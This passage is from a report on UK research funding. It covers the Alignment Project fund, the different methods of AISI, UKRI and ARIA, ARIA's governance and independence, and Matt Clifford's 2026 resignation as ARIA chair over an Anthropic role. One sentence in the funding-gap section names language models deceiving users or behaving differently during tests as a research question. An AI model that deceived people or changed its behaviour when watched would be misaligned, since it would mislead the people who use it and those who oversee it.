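The fund's public documents give no figure for UKRI's or ARIA's contribution. The government named both as backers in July 2025 and February 2026 without stating an amount, and its official grant notice, *The Alignment Project*, does not give one either. When applicants asked who was ultimately paying, AISI replied that a coalition of partners funded the grants and that DSIT funded AISI.

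Representatives of the two bodies described their support in general terms, without mentioning money. At the launch, Charlotte Deane of EPSRC spoke of "coordinating our efforts" with AISI and others. Nora Ammann, then a technical specialist at ARIA, said ARIA was proud to support the project. She was particularly interested in working together on mathematical assurances for advanced AI, which would complement Safeguarded AI.

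Some other contributions are easier to trace. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reported that a CIFAR programme funded two of its researchers' projects. DSIT funded the ELLIS Institute's grant. The Alignment Project therefore looks more like a shared competition in which different funders pay for different winners than a single pot of money. This is consistent with AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, under which recipients sign an agreement with "the funder(s)" and each funder may score applications by its own criteria.

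UKRI and ARIA may have paid for particular projects under these rules, or given AISI money to distribute. They may also have lent reviewers, or only endorsed the fund and shared their plans with AISI. Calling them co-funders implies that they paid, which is plausible, but nothing published so far confirms it.

Any payment was probably small by UKRI's standards. The whole £15 million announced at the launch is less than 1% of what UKRI plans to spend on AI between 2026 and 2030. That sum would matter more to ARIA, since it is about a quarter of the Safeguarded AI budget. A freedom of information request to UKRI or DSIT might settle the question, but ARIA is exempt from such requests.

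### A method between UKRI's and ARIA's

In the 2024 scheme that UKRI administered, people outside both UKRI and AISI reviewed every application before a panel saw the best ones. In the Alignment Project, AISI's researchers screen the applications first and then coach the finalists. This gives a small group of alignment specialists a lot of influence. They may recognise a good idea that a general reviewer would miss, and their coaching can help an economist or a mathematician who is new to alignment. But an approach that they think is misguided may never reach an independent reviewer.

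An ARIA programme director has more power than an AISI sponsor, and chooses teams whose work will fit together. For the software and user interfaces of Safeguarded AI, ARIA (2025) planned to divide £14.2 million among three to six teams, an average of at least £2.4 million each. It would decide after a year whether to continue. AISI's 60 projects are much smaller and do not depend on one another. AISI accepts theory, experiments and policy studies, provided they bear on alignment.

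The funders also differ in how they manage projects under way. AISI pays grants monthly in arrears, against milestones, and the sponsor typically has a monthly call with the team. This is closer supervision than most academics are used to. AISI's published rules allow for ending a grant when a team cannot complete its project. ARIA can also drop work because its own plans have changed, as it did with the original TA2.

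### Filling a gap or adding a third route

The fund mostly pays for work that neither UKRI nor ARIA has a programme for. ARIA's focus on proofs leaves out questions such as why a language model might deceive its users or behave differently during a test. UKRI could fund such research through its ordinary grants.

The Alignment Project can also support people whom UKRI's rules tend to exclude. In the Systemic AI Safety Grants, every project needed a UK-based leader, and no more than 30% of a grant could go to partners abroad. The Alignment Project can pay a team in California or Germany directly. AISI also invited independent researchers to apply and offered to find organisations that could receive the money for them.

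The fund comes closest to ARIA in theoretical research. Two of its advisers, Goldwasser and the Boston University computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, want research that provides "provable guarantees" of alignment, according to the AI Security Institute. ARIA funded Learning-Theoretic AI Safety, a project led by Vanessa Kosoy at the non-profit ALTER. Learning theory is also one of the Alignment Project's fields, so that fund could reasonably have supported the work too.

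There is no sign yet that the same teams are receiving money from both funders. None of the leaders of ARIA's 22 theory teams also leads one of the 20 Systemic AI Safety projects, although Oxford, Edinburgh, Southampton and University College London have researchers in both groups. None of the ARIA leaders heads any of the eight Alignment Project awards that AISI or the winners' institutions have described, either. Those eight are a small share of the 60 awards, so some of the other winners may have ARIA grants. AISI allows this if applicants declare it, so it should know if both funders are paying for the same work.

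Too little funding may now be a bigger problem than duplication for some of ARIA's researchers. By September 2026 ARIA had marked at least seven of the 22 theory projects as closed, including Kosoy's. The Alignment Project would have been the obvious next place for those teams to apply, but its only application window had closed a year earlier.

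## How ARIA's separate status has been tested, 2025 and 2026

Matt Clifford, ARIA's chair, and Ilan Gur, its departing chief executive, appeared before the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 September 2025. MPs asked whether officials had undermined ARIA's independence by questioning every payment from its sponsor department. In the following year, the government broke up the department that sponsored both ARIA and UKRI, and Clifford resigned over a job at Anthropic.

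### One business case

Public bodies usually have to write a business case, which sets out costs and expected benefits, before they start a large programme. ARIA has a single business case for everything it does, which the government approved once. ARIA does not return to DSIT or the Treasury for permission each time it starts or changes a programme, as Gur explained in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency* (2025). The government keeps the money until ARIA asks for a payment and explains what it is for. Only finance staff take part in that conversation, and they do not discuss the merits of programmes.

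Kit Malthouse, an MP on the committee, doubted it was that simple. In his experience, departments supervise the bodies they fund at this point, as the Home Office does with the Metropolitan Police. Clifford said this had not happened to ARIA. It had negotiated at length with the Treasury at the start, and neither he nor Gur knew of any request for savings in 2024, when the Treasury was seeking them across government. He credited civil servants with respecting the spirit of the ARIA Act as well as its letter.

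The arrangement therefore depends partly on goodwill, and Malthouse warned that the Treasury might one day object. It has also cost little so far. ARIA spent £16.5 million on research in its first two years, although Gur pointed out that it had committed about £400 million to programmes lasting three to five years. The Treasury may take more interest as ARIA's budget grows.

Ministers have more say over UKRI than over ARIA. Ian Chapman, UKRI's chief executive since 2025, explained how its budget is divided in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *UK Research and Innovation* (2026), the transcript of a hearing on 14 July. The research councils make recommendations to UKRI's executive, the executive makes its own to the board, and the board advises the secretary of state. The secretary of state and the Treasury then approve how much each council and major programme will get.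 UKRI also writes business cases for its larger programmes, such as £1 billion for quantum technology. Chapman said people should expect UKRI to follow the government's industrial strategy. ARIA's programmes do not have to, according to Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2025), which summarises an April 2025 hearing.

Ministers still do not pick UKRI's grants, and it can be hard to tell who is responsible for a decision. In 2026 the Science and Technology Facilities Council, the part of UKRI that funds particle physics and astronomy, had to save £160 million because its large facilities had become more expensive to run. Paul Drayson, a former science minister who sits in the Lords, asked Chapman repeatedly who had decided that physicists should bear the cost. Chapman denied that they had suffered more than other scientists. He said the government had approved the council's flat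 budget and UKRI had decided how to manage within it, using £135 million from elsewhere in the organisation to lessen the impact. Gur, by contrast, told MPs that if he and ARIA's 16 programme directors sat round a table, one of them could explain any project and he could defend the decision to fund it.

### Whether ARIA will grow cautious

Emily Darlington, another MP at the 2025 hearing, had helped to set up the Technology Strategy Board, which later became Innovate UK. The board's founders had also studied DARPA and tried to build in a willingness to take risks. Darlington was excited about ARIA, but told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that ARIA's creation felt almost like a failure, because the country had needed it only after Innovate UK lost that willingness. She asked how ARIA would avoid losing it too.

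Her argument is harder to answer than the 2021 complaint that UKRI could have had a high-risk division instead. If Darlington is right, Britain had already tried that. But the same history suggests that a new agency will also become more cautious as it ages, whether it sits inside UKRI or outside it.

Clifford, who had sat on Innovate UK's board, replied that the two bodies were set up very differently. Innovate UK's board does not govern the organisation, which has no separate mandate to take risks. ARIA's mandate is in law, which helps when it has to explain itself to the National Audit Office. Its board debates how much risk the agency should take overall but keeps out of individual programmes. Clifford had told a Lords hearing in November 2024 that he would be comfortable if all but one of ARIA's early programmes missed their stated goals.

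This explains why ARIA can take risks, but a timid board could still fund safe projects without breaking the Act. Clifford accepted that culture mattered as well as law. Gur put more weight on ARIA's small size, which lets a few people know every project well. That advantage will be difficult to keep if ARIA goes on adding programme directors, which is how Clifford told the Lords it could expand.

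The dispute over ARIA's research on cooling the climate is better evidence of its resilience. The programme upset many people, and Gur said it had attracted a great deal of misinformation. ARIA let a committee of international experts see the project proposals and criticise the programme in public without permission, but did not give them the power to stop projects. Gur thought committee decisions would narrow the range of research. The science secretary defended ARIA's independence, although it would have been easier not to, and the programme continued.

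UKRI has meanwhile begun to change in ways that Dominic Cummings might have liked. Chapman told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that traditional peer review was "not fit for purpose for the future". UKRI takes a median of 189 days to decide on an application, and he wants to more than halve that by 2031. It is testing other methods, including AI in assessment, alongside the normal process to compare the results. In March 2026 Innovate UK announced that it would back fewer companies with larger awards and pay them as they reach milestones. If these changes work, ARIA's methods will look less unusual, and the best remaining argument for keeping it separate will be its freedom from ministers.

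ARIA's leaders have presented it as dependent on UKRI, never as a replacement for it. Gur said in 2025 that ARIA would not succeed unless UKRI and Innovate UK were "wonderfully strong in the base". According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), his successor, Kathleen Fisher, told peers on 8 September 2026 that an agency like ARIA could not exist without one like UKRI to fund open-ended research and the scientific infrastructure that ARIA draws on. UKRI depends much less on ARIA, since it and its predecessors operated for decades without such an agency.

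### American investors and British regions

Because ARIA has no defence ministry to buy what it invents, it relies heavily on new companies to turn research into products. It has agreements with "activation partners", mostly investors and other organisations that help scientists start companies. One of them, Cambridge University Health Partners, is working out how to get ARIA's brain technologies to patients. But most of the partners are based in the United States, and Drayson has worried for some time that the benefits will go abroad.

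At the 2024 Lords hearing, Gur was asked who would own the results of work that ARIA was funding at Cornell University. He said the university would, because ARIA leaves intellectual property with the institutions it funds, whether British or foreign. If the owner licenses it to an organisation outside the UK, the UK receives an extra royalty.

Drayson returned to the subject with Fisher in 2026. He argued that Britain could already attract investment in discoveries and that its real difficulty was commercialising them. He feared that activation partners would become "acquisition partners" and help foreign investors take the best of ARIA's inventions. Fisher replied that the partners had to set up operations in the UK and invest all the money there. She thought a company's survival mattered more than where its investors came from, and that the risk was small compared with the benefit of getting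 research through the stage at which many companies fail. She added that keeping companies in Britain was not only ARIA's responsibility, Times Higher Education reported.

Fisher's conditions govern where the partners spend the money, but Drayson was worried about who would own a successful company ten years later. The royalty Gur described applies to licences, and it isn't obvious that it would help if a foreign firm bought the whole company. There is little evidence yet on either side, because ARIA's work had produced only about seven start-ups by September 2025. UKRI has the same problem. Chapman told peers that he wanted the return to be growth, jobs and tax revenue in the UK, and that UKRI was reviewing its own intellectual property terms.

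ARIA's independence has more effect on where in Britain it spends. In 2025 more than half of its funding went to London and the South East, and 0.8% went to the West Midlands. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that directors chose the proposals that best fitted their programmes, and that two of them were about to tour the regions to meet researchers. A year later Fisher admitted that ARIA's regional spread was still not what it wanted. Chapman could cite a £500 million fund that UKRI had designed with regional leaders, and the government has since decided to send that money directly to the regions in future. Ministers can redirect UKRI's money between regions in this way, but they can only ask ARIA to do the same.

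### After the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology

The government broke up DSIT in July 2026. ARIA's sponsor is now the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), as the minister for science, innovation and investment confirmed in a letter to the Commons committee (McDonald, 2026). UKRI appears to have moved there too, because the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, chose the preferred candidate to lead Research England, according to UKRI's *Preferred candidate named for Research England Executive Chair*.

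AISI's position is less clear. It seems to be the responsibility of Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, but it is uncertain whether BIST or the Cabinet Office runs it. Narayan attends Cabinet and belongs to both departments. McDonald left the committee's questions about AI safety for him to answer. In September the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which shadows BIST, invited AISI to give evidence on AI security (*Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*, 2026).

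The reorganisation did not change ARIA's legal protections. But Clifford had attributed much of ARIA's freedom to its good relationship with DSIT, and ARIA now had to build one with a new department, starting with a serious problem over Clifford.

### Clifford's job at Anthropic

Malthouse asked in 2025 what would stop ARIA's programme directors from leaving to join organisations they had funded, though nobody asked about the chair. Gur said that directors could not fund anything in which they had a financial interest, but that ARIA was still writing its rules for leavers.

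Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to join Anthropic, according to McDonald. They concluded that he could continue to chair ARIA if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and did not let it profit from what he knew. The interim permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, agreed to these terms in August.

Anthropic's hiring of ARIA's chair became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan. Her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), described the job as a global lobbying role. She saw "a clear conflict of interest" in combining it with chairing a public body that funds so much AI research, and asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

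On 6 September Clifford decided to resign, and he announced it the next day. He said he did not want the new job to distract from ARIA's work (*Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The safeguards had been public for five days, according to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026). Fisher told peers on 8 September that she understood the concern but that ARIA had played no part in the decision.

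McDonald agreed that Clifford would stay until 6 November, under a longer set of conditions, to allow an orderly handover. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, though this did not affect the Alignment Project, which both already backed. Clifford could not use his position to help Anthropic's fundraising or public profile. ARIA had to report to BIST every fortnight on how it was applying the conditions.

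The failure of judgement was mainly the government's. Officials had a month to consider the conflict before the public knew of it, and the arrangement they approved collapsed within a week of becoming public. McDonald defended the safeguards but ordered a review of how BIST handles conflicts of interest. ARIA's special freedoms did not cause the problem, because officials were applying a general code of conduct for board members of public bodies. The same thing could happen at UKRI. UKRI reported that MPs questioned its new chair, Leszek Borysiewicz, before he took up the post in July 2026, but MPs at such a hearing cannot anticipate a job that someone accepts years later.

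Conflicts of interest matter more at ARIA, however. Ministers do not review its programmes and the public cannot examine them under freedom of information law, so everyone has to place more trust in the people who run it. In this case the pressure came from a parliamentary committee, which cannot dismiss ARIA's chair but could ask awkward questions in public.

None of this is evidence that ARIA gave Anthropic a grant or favoured it in any other way, and Onwurah did not allege that it had. Clifford would have had little opportunity to favour Anthropic, since the board stays out of funding decisions. Safeguarded AI did come to rely on AI companies' models while he was chair, but David Dalrymple and Gur made that decision. Inside information was a more realistic concern, because a chair hears about plans before they are public and still knows them after recusing himself from future meetings.

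BIST was to begin arrangements for appointing a successor before Clifford left. It does not appear to have named one by early December 2026.
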